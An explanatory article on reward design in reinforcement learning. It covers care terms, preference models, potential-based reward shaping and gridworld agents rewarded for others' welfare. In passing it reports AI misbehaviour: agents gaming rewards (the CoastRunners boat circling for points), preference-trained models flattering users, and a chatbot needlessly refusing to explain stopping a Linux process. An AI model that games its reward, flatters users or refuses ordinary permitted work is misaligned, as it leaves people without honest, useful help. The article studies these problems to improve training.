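# Adding a care term to the task reward in reinforcement learning

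## What a care term is and how it differs from a learned preference model

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software, which the field calls an agent, acts in some environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts its behaviour so that the rewards add up to more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the basic loop: the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and updates its policy. The state is how things stand in the environment at that moment. The policy is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent chooses its actions. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward it collects over an episode, and designers often discount rewards that arrive late:

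return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ is the reward for the second, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

In a standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an office robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has to clear three sweet wrappers from the far side of a room. Its designer gives it 10 points when the floor is clear and takes off 1 point per step so that it does not dawdle. These points are the task reward, which scores how well the agent does its job. The straight path takes six steps and knocks over the vase, while the path around the vase takes eight. Without discounting, the straight path returns 10 − 6 = 4 and the detour 10 − 8 = 2, so a robot that learns well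 will learn to break the vase.

The reward does not include the vase, so outcomes with a broken vase and a whole one earn the same reward, and the agent will break the vase to save two steps, without any malice or malfunction. In this sense, an agent is indifferent to whatever its reward omits. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment may disrupt the rest of it for even a tiny advantage on the task. They also expected such disruption to be harmful on average, since the present state of a room or a city often reflects what people want, and a change that ignores their wishes is more likely to make it worse than better.

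Penalizing the robot for breaking vases would protect the vases, but not the electrical socket it might short out or the wall it might scrape, and a designer who tries to list every such thing will miss some. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small simulated test environments, also argues against hand-written lists because they take a lot of labour and fail easily. Researchers have therefore looked for a more general second score.

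### The care term

A care term is a second reward or penalty that scores the agent's effect on the welfare or safety of others, including the user. The simplest way to use one is to add it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + w × care

The number w is the care weight. Care is −1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it survives. The straight path now earns 4 − w and the detour still earns 2, so the robot takes the detour when w exceeds 2. Below that weight, the care term doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

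Whoever sets the weight w decides how many extra steps the robot will take to save the vase, whether or not they think of it that way. At w = 3, the robot will take a detour of two extra steps. If furniture forces a detour of four extra steps, the straight path scores higher (4 − 3 = 1 against 10 − 10 = 0), so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

Deciding what the care score should measure is harder than deciding its weight. Much early work on the vase problem penalised any change to the environment. Amodei and colleagues regarded this as a stand-in for the real concern, harm to other people's interests, because there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everybody likes. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues built on that remark by scoring their agent on the returns that others in the environment could expect afterwards, weighted by "caring coefficients".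 Their score concerns others' welfare directly, whereas a count of moved objects relies on the assumption that people mind when things move.

### The preference model

For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward. Most people can recognise a backflip, but almost none could define one as a formula over a simulated robot's joint angles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learned the reward from people's choices instead. The system showed a person two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one, marked them as equally good, or marked that they could not compare them. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained with the network's predicted score as its reward while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour.

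Such a network is a preference model: a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, then used as a reward. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If a = 2 and b = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.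 Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction from 73% to 71% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the difference in scores.

The method needed human feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and raters could teach the agent new behaviours such as the backflip with about an hour of their time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* later applied the same idea to text. Contractors compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, a preference model learned from their choices, and a language model was trained using that model's scores as its reward. Human judges preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained this way to those from a model nine times larger that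 had only imitated human-written summaries.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1 between two outputs means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a rater picks the higher-scoring one. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose, not how much is at stake. It is about 4.6 if 99 raters in 100 prefer the tidier of two harmless answers, but zero if raters split evenly between two answers, one of which could get a bystander hurt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real choices also violate two of the formula's assumptions, that only score differences matter and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

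### Where the two differ

A designer who writes a care term defines what it measures, such as the number of vases broken or the returns others can still obtain, so anyone can read the definition and dispute it. A preference model learns from raters' choices between outputs. This is useful when nobody can say what makes one output better than another, but the resulting score reflects whatever influenced the raters, which no one has written down.

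The quantity is easy to state for vases, but sometimes nobody can yet supply it. The long-run welfare of someone who talks to a chatbot every day, for example, is very hard to measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the established methods, repeated diaries and panel studies that follow people over time, do not scale to the needs of model training. Even in a good study, it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behavior, because so much else is happening to them.

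The two scores also tend to count different people. A care term covers the parties the agent affects, if its designer has identified them correctly, while a preference model represents whoever did the judging. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, likens a model trained on rater preferences to one that gives the answer a focus group would most approve of. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that pooling comparisons from many people yields a single score that reflects how the designers sampled and combined them, not an underlying "human preference". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that training for the current user's satisfaction leaves effects on everyone else mostly invisible. For example, when a user asks for help with an angry message to a sister, only the user rates the draft.

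A user's judgment can miss even the user's own interests. Denton and colleagues describe flattering answers that comfort people in the moment while weakening their ability to reflect or to resolve a conflict. The user approves of the comfort but has no occasion to rate the later effects. The definition of a care term therefore includes the user among the "others". For the same reason, user approval, which OpenAI added as a reward in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, belongs with preferences rather than care, however kindly it was meant. Caring for someone against their present wishes is open to the objection of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would respond by making a well-being mode optional, requiring the assistant to justify its disagreement and letting the user overrule it. That seems a fair answer where only the user's welfare is at stake, but it doesn't address the sister's interests.

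A care term and a preference model also differ in what they score. A care term typically scores an effect in the world, such as whether the vase is broken. A preference model scores an output, and in the usual training of language models there is nothing else to score. Lambert describes each episode of this training as one prompt and one completion, where the completion has no influence on the next prompt. Anything the reader later does with the answer happens outside training. The difference is smaller for robots, because a rater who watches a clip of the cleaning robot may well see the vase fall, though not any harm that happens after the clip ends.

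Finally, care terms and learned preference models fail in different ways. A care term typically fails because its proxy, the quantity it measures, doesn't match the welfare it stands for. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty on the distance between the present state of a room and its initial state. This penalty gives a robot reason to resist every change, including changes people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing solves that problem, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Denton and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in recommender systems, where platforms moved from clicks to long-term retention as a measure of lasting value to the user, although people also keep returning to things they are addicted to.

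Preference models typically err by copying the biases of their judges. The contractors in OpenAI's summarisation work tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, the share of comparisons that its larger model won against human-written summaries fell from 70 to 65 per cent, so the bias explained less than half of the gain. Models similarly learn to flatter from raters who reward agreement. A preference model also becomes a poor proxy for human judgment when another model is optimised too hard against its score, because it was trained on only a limited range of examples. When OpenAI did this with its summariser, the summary of a 28-year-old's hesitant post about taking up gymnastics degenerated into misspelt abuse.

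These differences are tendencies, and many real rewards have features of both kinds. A care term can itself come from human judgments. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a penalty on side effects across many tasks, and in Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, raters label help and harm separately so that each gets its own learned score. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, combined the two more closely by using a preference-based reward to train for care. The language model writes a reply, then writes the other person's next message, and trains on the reward that person would have received, which it estimates with its own preference-based reward. Hewson acknowledges that the scheme assumes other people want what the model's reward favours, and that it takes no account of an unseen third party whom the user asks the model to treat badly.

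Whether a model trained on human ratings is a preference model or a care term depends on the question the raters answered. It is a preference model if they said which output they liked better, and a care term if they judged whether an output would injure somebody. A care term trained this way reproduces the raters' errors about injury.

### Intended change and distortion

A care term is supposed to change behaviour, and the change usually lowers the task reward. The robot that goes around the vase leaves it intact but earns 2 points on its task instead of a possible 4. A designer who thinks 2 points is too much to lose for an intact vase can lower the weight w.

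Distortion is a change for the worse that brings no benefit. It takes two forms. The agent may do its task less well without making anyone better off, or it may game the care score, raising the score without improving the welfare it is meant to measure.

A small change to the cleaning robot example shows the needless kind of loss. Suppose the designer wants to protect more than vases and subtracts w from the reward for every object the robot moves, so the three wrappers now count as well. The straight path scores 4 − 4w, the detour 2 − 3w, and standing still 0. The straight path scores highest for any w below 1, and standing still scores highest for any w above 1. The detour, which everybody wanted, does not win at any weight. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a non-profit that works on risks from technology, warned that a penalty on all impact could leave a robot useless, because every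 action has some impact.

If the weight w is positive and training finds the policy with the highest weighted sum, no other policy beats the chosen one on both scores. So when an agent gives up task performance without protecting anyone, either the care score measures the wrong thing or training has not found the best policy. If the care score is wrong, changing w will not fix it.

In a well-known example of useless caution from 2023, a user asked a chatbot how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. The chatbot replied that it could not help to harm processes "or any other living being", which withheld the answer without making anyone safer. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since developers' data guidelines and the standing instructions given to the deployed model also contributed.

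People game rewards too. Christian retells how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found that she was giving the boy lots of water so that he would need to go more often. Gans had in effect written a care term, but it counted acts of help when he cared about the brother's comfort. A reward for helping always carries this risk if the agent can also create the need for help. Penalties can go wrong as well. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot penalised for its power to affect things might smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

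OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of reward gaming in machine learning. In the racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) traced the behaviour to the reward for hitting targets, which had made circling the best policy, so the agent had learned correctly from a bad reward. A care term that rewards repeatable good deeds has the same structure as the reward for hitting targets.

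How much room there is for either kind of distortion depends partly on how the designer combines the two scores. Besides the weighted sum there are five other methods in use:

- A weighted sum adds the care term, multiplied by w, to the task reward, so that a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a harm.
- A constraint lets the agent maximise its task reward only while a harm score, called a cost, stays under a limit, much like the "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues suggested for the cleaning robot.
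- A product multiplies the scores together, so that a zero on one of them cancels whatever the other has earned.
- A gated reward pays out only if another reward has reached a threshold.
- A change to action choice leaves the task reward alone and marks down harmful actions at the moment when the agent picks one.
- A share of the training data goes to examples that the designer scores for care, while the remaining examples keep their ordinary task reward.

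## When an added reward changes what the agent should do

Care terms are meant to change an agent's behaviour. But the best-known theorem about added rewards, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, comes from research with the opposite aim of helping an agent learn its task faster without changing what it finally does. Many tasks give no reward until the end, so an agent that begins by acting at random may go a long time without any reward to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping.

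In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm added such a reward to a simulated bicycle task. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in lecture slides that share the theorem paper's title. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. Since a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, an agent that goes forward and back gains 1 point per round trip, and without discounting it can do this for ever.

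### The theorem and its proof

The solution is to attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s (Φ is the Greek capital phi). Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F never changes the best policy, whatever potentials the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, will alter the best policy in some environment. On the bicycle's road, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give the agent 3 points for each step forward, but they also take away 3 points for each step back. The agent therefore loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

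The first half of the theorem follows from adding up F along a path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

Multiplied out, this contains γΦ(s₁) once with a plus and once with a minus, and the same goes for γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends survive:

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

A path of n steps leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) in the same way. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is already set. It may be able to influence γⁿΦ(sₙ) by choosing where to finish, so the proof needs that term to vanish. In an endless task with γ below 1, the term approaches zero as n grows if the potentials are bounded. For tasks that end, the usual convention is to set the potential to zero in every final state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include this convention in their definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation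 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Under these conditions, the potential shifts the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). A policy's expected return is an average over paths, so it shifts by that amount too, leaving the ranking of policies and the differences between their expected returns unchanged. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

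The converse is easiest to see without discounting. If an added reward does not have the potential form, at least two routes between the same two states collect different totals of it. Suppose the agent must choose between these routes, and the task reward favours the one with the lower total by a small margin. If this margin is smaller than the difference between the totals, the added reward reverses the choice.

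This only shows that trouble exists in *some* environment. In a particular environment, many other additions are harmless, and Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. An addition leaves the best policies unchanged exactly when each state s can be given a value Ψ(s) (psi) such that the new reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state averages Ψ(s) for every action that was best before, and less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The vase penalty with a care weight below 2 left the cleaning robot's route unchanged, and it passes this test although it is not a potential.

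### A penalty that the robot gets back

The cleaning robot example, with simpler numbers, shows what the theorem means for a care term. The robot loses 1 point per step, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the job takes three steps through the vase or five steps around it. With the task reward alone, the robot breaks the vase because a return of −3 is higher than −5. A plain penalty of 10 for breaking the vase changes the returns to −13 through it and −5 around it, so the robot goes around.

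Now suppose the designer has heard of the theorem and writes the same penalty as a potential. Φ is −10 in every state where the vase is broken, 0 in every state where it is whole, and 0 once the task has ended. If the vase breaks on the second step, the path through it looks like this:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: towards the vase | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
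| 2: the vase breaks | 0 | −10 | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| 3: the task ends | −10 | 0 | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Whole path | | | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The robot loses 10 points when the vase breaks and gets them back on the last step. The detour still scores −5, so the robot breaks the vase. A larger penalty does not help, because the robot gets the larger amount back too.

The designer could withhold the refund by keeping the potential at −10 whenever the task ends with a broken vase. The path would then score −13 and the robot would go around. But the potential would no longer be zero in every final state, so the guarantee would not hold, and the term would be the same as the plain penalty.

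In a task with no last step, the agent still gets the penalty back, but gradually. With γ = 0.9, the step that breaks the vase adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. Every later step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 for as long as the vase stays broken. Discounted back to the step that broke the vase, these later rewards sum to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the loss.

The theorem is therefore useful for additions meant only to speed up learning. A care term is needed when the best policy for the task harms somebody. It must then change the best policy, so it cannot have the potential form. A potential can't break a tie either: if the detour also took three steps, both routes would score −3 with or without the potential, and the robot would have no reason to spare the vase.

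Several common algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward will follow each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a learner makes the same updates throughout training whether it receives potential-based rewards or starts with estimates based on the potentials. A care term written as a potential therefore amounts to an initial guess that broken vases are bad, which experience with the task reward then corrects.

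### Advice that fades

Potentials are awkward to write because people tend to give advice about actions ("go right here"), not scores for states. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trained. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in the method's proof. The method corrected for the potential's initial value, but should have corrected for its current value at every step. They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent never settled on the shortest route. With the error fixed, the agent found that route, but good advice now slowed its learning.

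Their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent keeps two estimates for each action a in state s: Q(s, a), the task reward it expects to follow, and A(s, a), the advice reward it expects to follow. When it picks what currently looks best, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ × A(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a number the designer sets. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent acts on the task estimate alone, so even terrible advice cannot spoil the final policy. In the experiments, agents with good advice learned faster than unadvised ones, on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart. Agents with bad advice still found the best route on the small grid. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to make good advice fade slowly and bad advice fade quickly, which a designer can't do without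 knowing how good the advice is.

If the advice is "minus 10 for a broken vase", fading it out removes the care along with the risk. Suppose the robot's estimates are already accurate and C is 100, the value used on the larger grid. The path through the vase scores −3 − 10ξ and the detour scores −5, so the robot takes the detour while ξ is above 0.2, which lasts for 80 episodes. The two paths tie for one episode, and then the robot goes through the vase, as it will in every home where it is later put to work. The method protects vases during most of those early episodes, which is useful if the robot trains in a real room. A designer who wants lasting protection could keep ξ fixed, as some text-game agents do with a moral penalty, but would give up the guarantee.

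### Extra rewards that change during training

More recent work extends the guarantee to rewards that are too complicated to write as a fixed potential. Most of it concerns intrinsic motivation, in which the agent earns a bonus based on its own experience, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. Such a bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state, so it depends on the agent's history as well as the state.

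Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert these bonuses by subtracting them later. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and on the last step of the episode the designer subtracts them all, scaled up to offset the discounting. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a chosen delay. The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. The second condition excludes bonuses for "empowerment", which reward the agent for keeping its options open, because their size depends partly on future actions.

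The idea was tested on a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the comparison that used the largest bonus, an agent given no bonus almost never reached the goal and averaged 635 steps per episode. The ordinary exploration bonus cut the average to 62, but the agent still took extra steps to collect more of it. Subtracting each bonus ten steps later cut the average to 38, so the method clearly works for exploration. When the end-of-episode version is applied to a penalty for breaking the vase, it takes off 10 points at the breakage and gives them back on the last step, as in the table above.

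Cancelling a bonus at the end of an episode stops working when episodes are long. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, cancelling an early bonus at the end means multiplying it by roughly 10¹⁹. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents trained this way never scored. Agents trained with policy-invariant explicit shaping did well at first in the same game, but got worse as the bonus faded and did not recover.

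Their replacement keeps the extra reward throughout training and corrects it only where it would change the agent's choice. The agent estimates future task reward and future extra reward separately. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, the correction lowers the extra reward until the action is also worse in total. If the action is at least as good for the task, the correction raises the extra reward where necessary to make the action at least as good in total. This works without fixed episodes or restrictions on what the extra reward depends on. It needs reasonably accurate estimates and a training algorithm that won't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. A variant that phases the correction in gradually outscored the ordinary exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. The method also covers rewards that can't be expressed as a potential,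 such as an extra reward equal to the task reward, which doubles every score and leaves the best policy unchanged.

With a care term, the correction perversely penalizes the robot for sparing the vase. This happens even in the method's ideal form, where all the estimates are exact. With the plain penalty of 10, the path that is best for the task scores −13 and the detour scores −5. To restore the task's ranking, the method subtracts slightly more than 8 points when the robot steps onto the detour.

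Designers may also revise a potential while the agent is still learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of such methods, gives the form that keeps the guarantee:

Fₖ(s, s′) = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the revisions, with one revision per step. The potential the agent gains on entering a state must be the same one it gives up on leaving, or the terms will not cancel. Suppose the broken vase counts as −10 when the robot enters that state, and a revision changes this to −4 before it leaves. The robot then gets back only 4, the path scores −9, and the robot goes around the vase only because the value happened to change in between. Had the revision gone to −16, the path would have scored +3 and the robot would have gained from breaking the vase. Bahrpeyma notes that common training techniques, such as reusing stored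 experience, can put revisions and steps out of sync. The guarantee also applies only to terms added to a task reward, not to a retrained preference model that replaces the task reward.

### Using a potential alongside a care term

Potentials can still help an agent learn to take care if the reward they are added to already includes the care term. With the plain penalty of 10 in place, the best policy is the detour, and by the theorem it remains the best whatever potential is added. The designer can add a potential that falls as the robot gets close to the vase, so that the robot learns to keep away before it has broken many. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same arrangement for pole balancing, where the reward penalises only a crash. A potential that falls as the pole leans gives the agent early evidence that tipping is bad. A badly chosen potential can still waste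 exploration and slow learning.

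## Gridworld agents rewarded for the welfare of others

Designers don't have to list what an agent should protect if its care term measures what other people can still achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed such a term in *Be Considerate* and tested it in gridworlds, simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time.

### Payment for the state the agent leaves behind

In the basic version, only one agent learns, and the others follow fixed habits. The agent finishes its task alone before the others use the same place, as when a robot cleans a house before the residents come home. The designer describes the others with value functions. A value function V gives the return someone can expect when starting from each state. The designer lists several possible value functions and assigns each a probability P(V). Two functions on the list may represent two people or two guesses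 about one person.

On every step but the last, the agent receives α₁ × task reward. On the last step, which leaves the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where Σ means a sum over the whole list. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients, and when α₁ is 1, α₂ is simply the care weight. With α₂ = 0 the agent considers only its task, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its task reward altogether. Unlike a potential, the extra payment does not cancel out by the end, so it can change the best policy.

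The average result can be good even when one person does badly, so there are other ways to compute the care term. In an invented example, the agent has finished with a tool, and Ann and Ben are equally likely to need it next. Each loses 1 point per step, so a return of −10 means ten steps of work.

| Where the agent leaves the tool | Ann | Ben | Average | Worst case | No harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
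| Near Ann | −2 | −14 | −8 | −14 | −12 |
| Halfway | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −10 |
| Where it was | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The average is highest when the agent leaves the tool at Ann's end of the room. The worst-case term is the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with nonzero probability, and it is highest when the agent leaves the tool halfway. The no-harm-only term is Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. It caps each person's return at its starting level, so the agent gets no reward for Ann's gain, while Ben's loss counts in full. Leaving the tool halfway and leaving it alone then give the same reward, and the agent does whichever takes less work.

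Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues saw this pattern with six agents who all wanted to play with one doll. When the acting agent was rewarded for the average outcome, it left the doll close to most of the others. When it was rewarded for the worst outcome, it put the doll where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. When it was rewarded only for avoiding harm, it left the doll where it was, because any move would have hurt one agent. Even this reward does not rule out harm, since an agent can harm a person in one way and make up for it in another.

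A further version gives each person i a separate coefficient αᵢ and rewards the agent according to whoever is worst off, meaning the person with the lowest αᵢ × expected return. This reward averages over the possible value functions for each person before comparing people, whereas the worst-case reward depends only on the possible value function that gives the lowest value, however improbable it is.

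Separate coefficients also let a designer favour some people over others. In one test, three agents cross a grid and lose 1 point per step, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path. If the acting agent's coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden, and if the coefficient is 1, it goes around. At 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the long way. If the fence prevents one trespass by agent 3, it saves agent 2 only 20 points.

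### Two agents and one key

The clearest numbers come from Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. The acting agent has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. It loses 1 point per step. There is only one key, and if the acting agent leaves with it, the second agent cannot make its own box and loses 100 points.

In this experiment both agents act at the same time, so the care term pays on every step instead of at the end:

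α₁ × own reward + α₂ × second agent's reward

The second agent follows a fixed rule. It takes the key if the key is available, collects the hammer and the wood, makes its box and puts the key back. If the key is missing, it collects everything else and waits. With α₁ = 1, the acting agent learned three different policies as α₂ rose:

| α₂ | What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
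|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching points follow from the returns. The acting agent scores −24 − 123α₂ if it leaves with the key and −25 − 33α₂ if it returns it. These are equal when 90α₂ = 1, so returning the key scores higher when α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first scores −33 − 25α₂. This equals −25 − 33α₂ when 8α₂ = 8, so the acting agent lets the second agent go first when α₂ exceeds 1.

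At the lower switching point, the acting agent gives up 1 point and the second agent gains 90, which is what the designer would hope for. Almost any positive weight on the care term is enough to produce this result, so the designer doesn't need to know the right value precisely. At the upper switching point, the acting agent loses 8 points and the second agent gains 8. The total stays at −58, and the care term only changes which agent waits for the key.

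More generally, with α₁ = 1, the agent will give up c points to save the other agent b points whenever α₂b is greater than c. If α₂ is 1, it makes exactly those sacrifices that raise the total. With a lower weight, it still makes only sacrifices that raise the total, but it misses some of them. With a higher weight, it may give up more points than it saves, as with the garden fence. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues observed this in another Craft-World experiment, where the second agent arrived after the first had left. The first agent could give up 12 points to carry extra wood to the factory for the second. With a high enough weight it did so, and the average reward of the two agents fell.

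### What the reward requires

Adding other people's expected returns to the agent's reward at the last step can give the agent a reason never to finish. Those returns are often negative, since everything people do takes effort, and the agent avoids this penalty by never reaching the last step. Suppose that γ is 0.9, α₂ is 1, each step gives a reward of −1 and the next person's expected return is −33. Finishing on the next step scores −1 + 0.9 × (−33) = −30.7. Wandering forever scores −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, so the agent does better by never finishing.

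Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that an agent will not run forever to avoid a penalty at the end if there is no discounting, every step loses points and the agent is able to finish. An endless run then loses infinitely many points, which is worse than any final penalty. All their experiments met these conditions. The guarantee does not cover designers who use discounting, as most do.

The problem of comparing welfare between people is harder to fix. The total of −58 is meaningful because both Craft-World agents lose 1 point per step. But nothing in the method shows that the garden owner's 20-point penalty for a trespass is equivalent to twenty steps of walking for someone else. If the designer had set the penalty for the same annoyance at 2,000, a coefficient of 0.03 would have been enough to get the fence built. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the caring coefficients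 could put everyone's welfare on the same scale, but admit that the right values may be hard to find.

The method also requires knowledge of what others value. In most of the experiments, the acting agent knew the other agents' value functions exactly. A designer of a real system would have to estimate them from observation, simulation or surveys, and a wrong estimate can produce an agent that does harm while its care score rises. One variant, which needs less information, rewards the agent according to the share of others who will be able to start their tasks, regardless of what those tasks are worth to them. In the test of this variant, an agent had to put back a mail room key that five others might need. With α₂ = 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. With α₂ = 5, it chose a room open to four, and with α₂ = 25, it walked to the common area, which all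 five could reach.

People also need to know what the agent has done. If a robot moves a key to a more convenient hook without telling anyone, the next person may look for it in the old place. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on what others know and believe, but describes the general problem as an open challenge.

### Imagining the other agent's place

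If the designer can't find out what others value, the agent could use its own rewards as a guess. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that asks, in effect, what it would expect to earn if it and the other agent swapped places. It learns the usual estimate Q(s, a) of its own future reward. It also learns a second estimate, which it uses to choose its actions, and after each step it moves that estimate towards the target

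β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s_swap, a′)

Here r is the agent's own reward and s′ is the state it has reached. The state s_swap is the same scene with the two agents' positions exchanged, and "max" means the value of the best next action a′. β sets how selfish the agent is. When β is 1, the agent learns in the ordinary way, and when β is 0, it considers only its estimate of the other agent's return.

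In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever stood above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, whereas a harmed cat only disappeared. The designers did not include the cat in the robot's reward. The robot learned from its own injuries that being hit is bad, and it applied this lesson to the cat by evaluating the scene with the two of them swapped.

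Less selfish robots, those with a lower β, harmed fewer cats but learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. Care conflicted with the task because the cat was the only danger in the room, and a robot that got rid of it was safe. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

The other test had a robot and a human collecting nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, while a split of five and four earns the pair 4.0 + 3.4 = 7.4. Robots with β = 0.5 divided the batteries most equally. Fully selfish robots took many more batteries, and robots with β = 0.25 ended up with less than the human.

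Swapping places works for batteries and collisions because the same things help or harm both agents. Bussmann and colleagues give an example where it fails: a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would be bad for a cat. An equally serious problem is that a robot that has never suffered some kind of harm has no experience from which to predict it for others. The tests also relied on hand-written code to construct the swapped scene, even when the robot couldn't see the cat, and on having only one other agent to consider.

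### Keeping options open

Another substitute ignores other people's rewards and asks what remains possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They therefore pay the agent for its ability to carry out an unknown future task in the same place:

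extra reward = w × D(s) × Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ(s)

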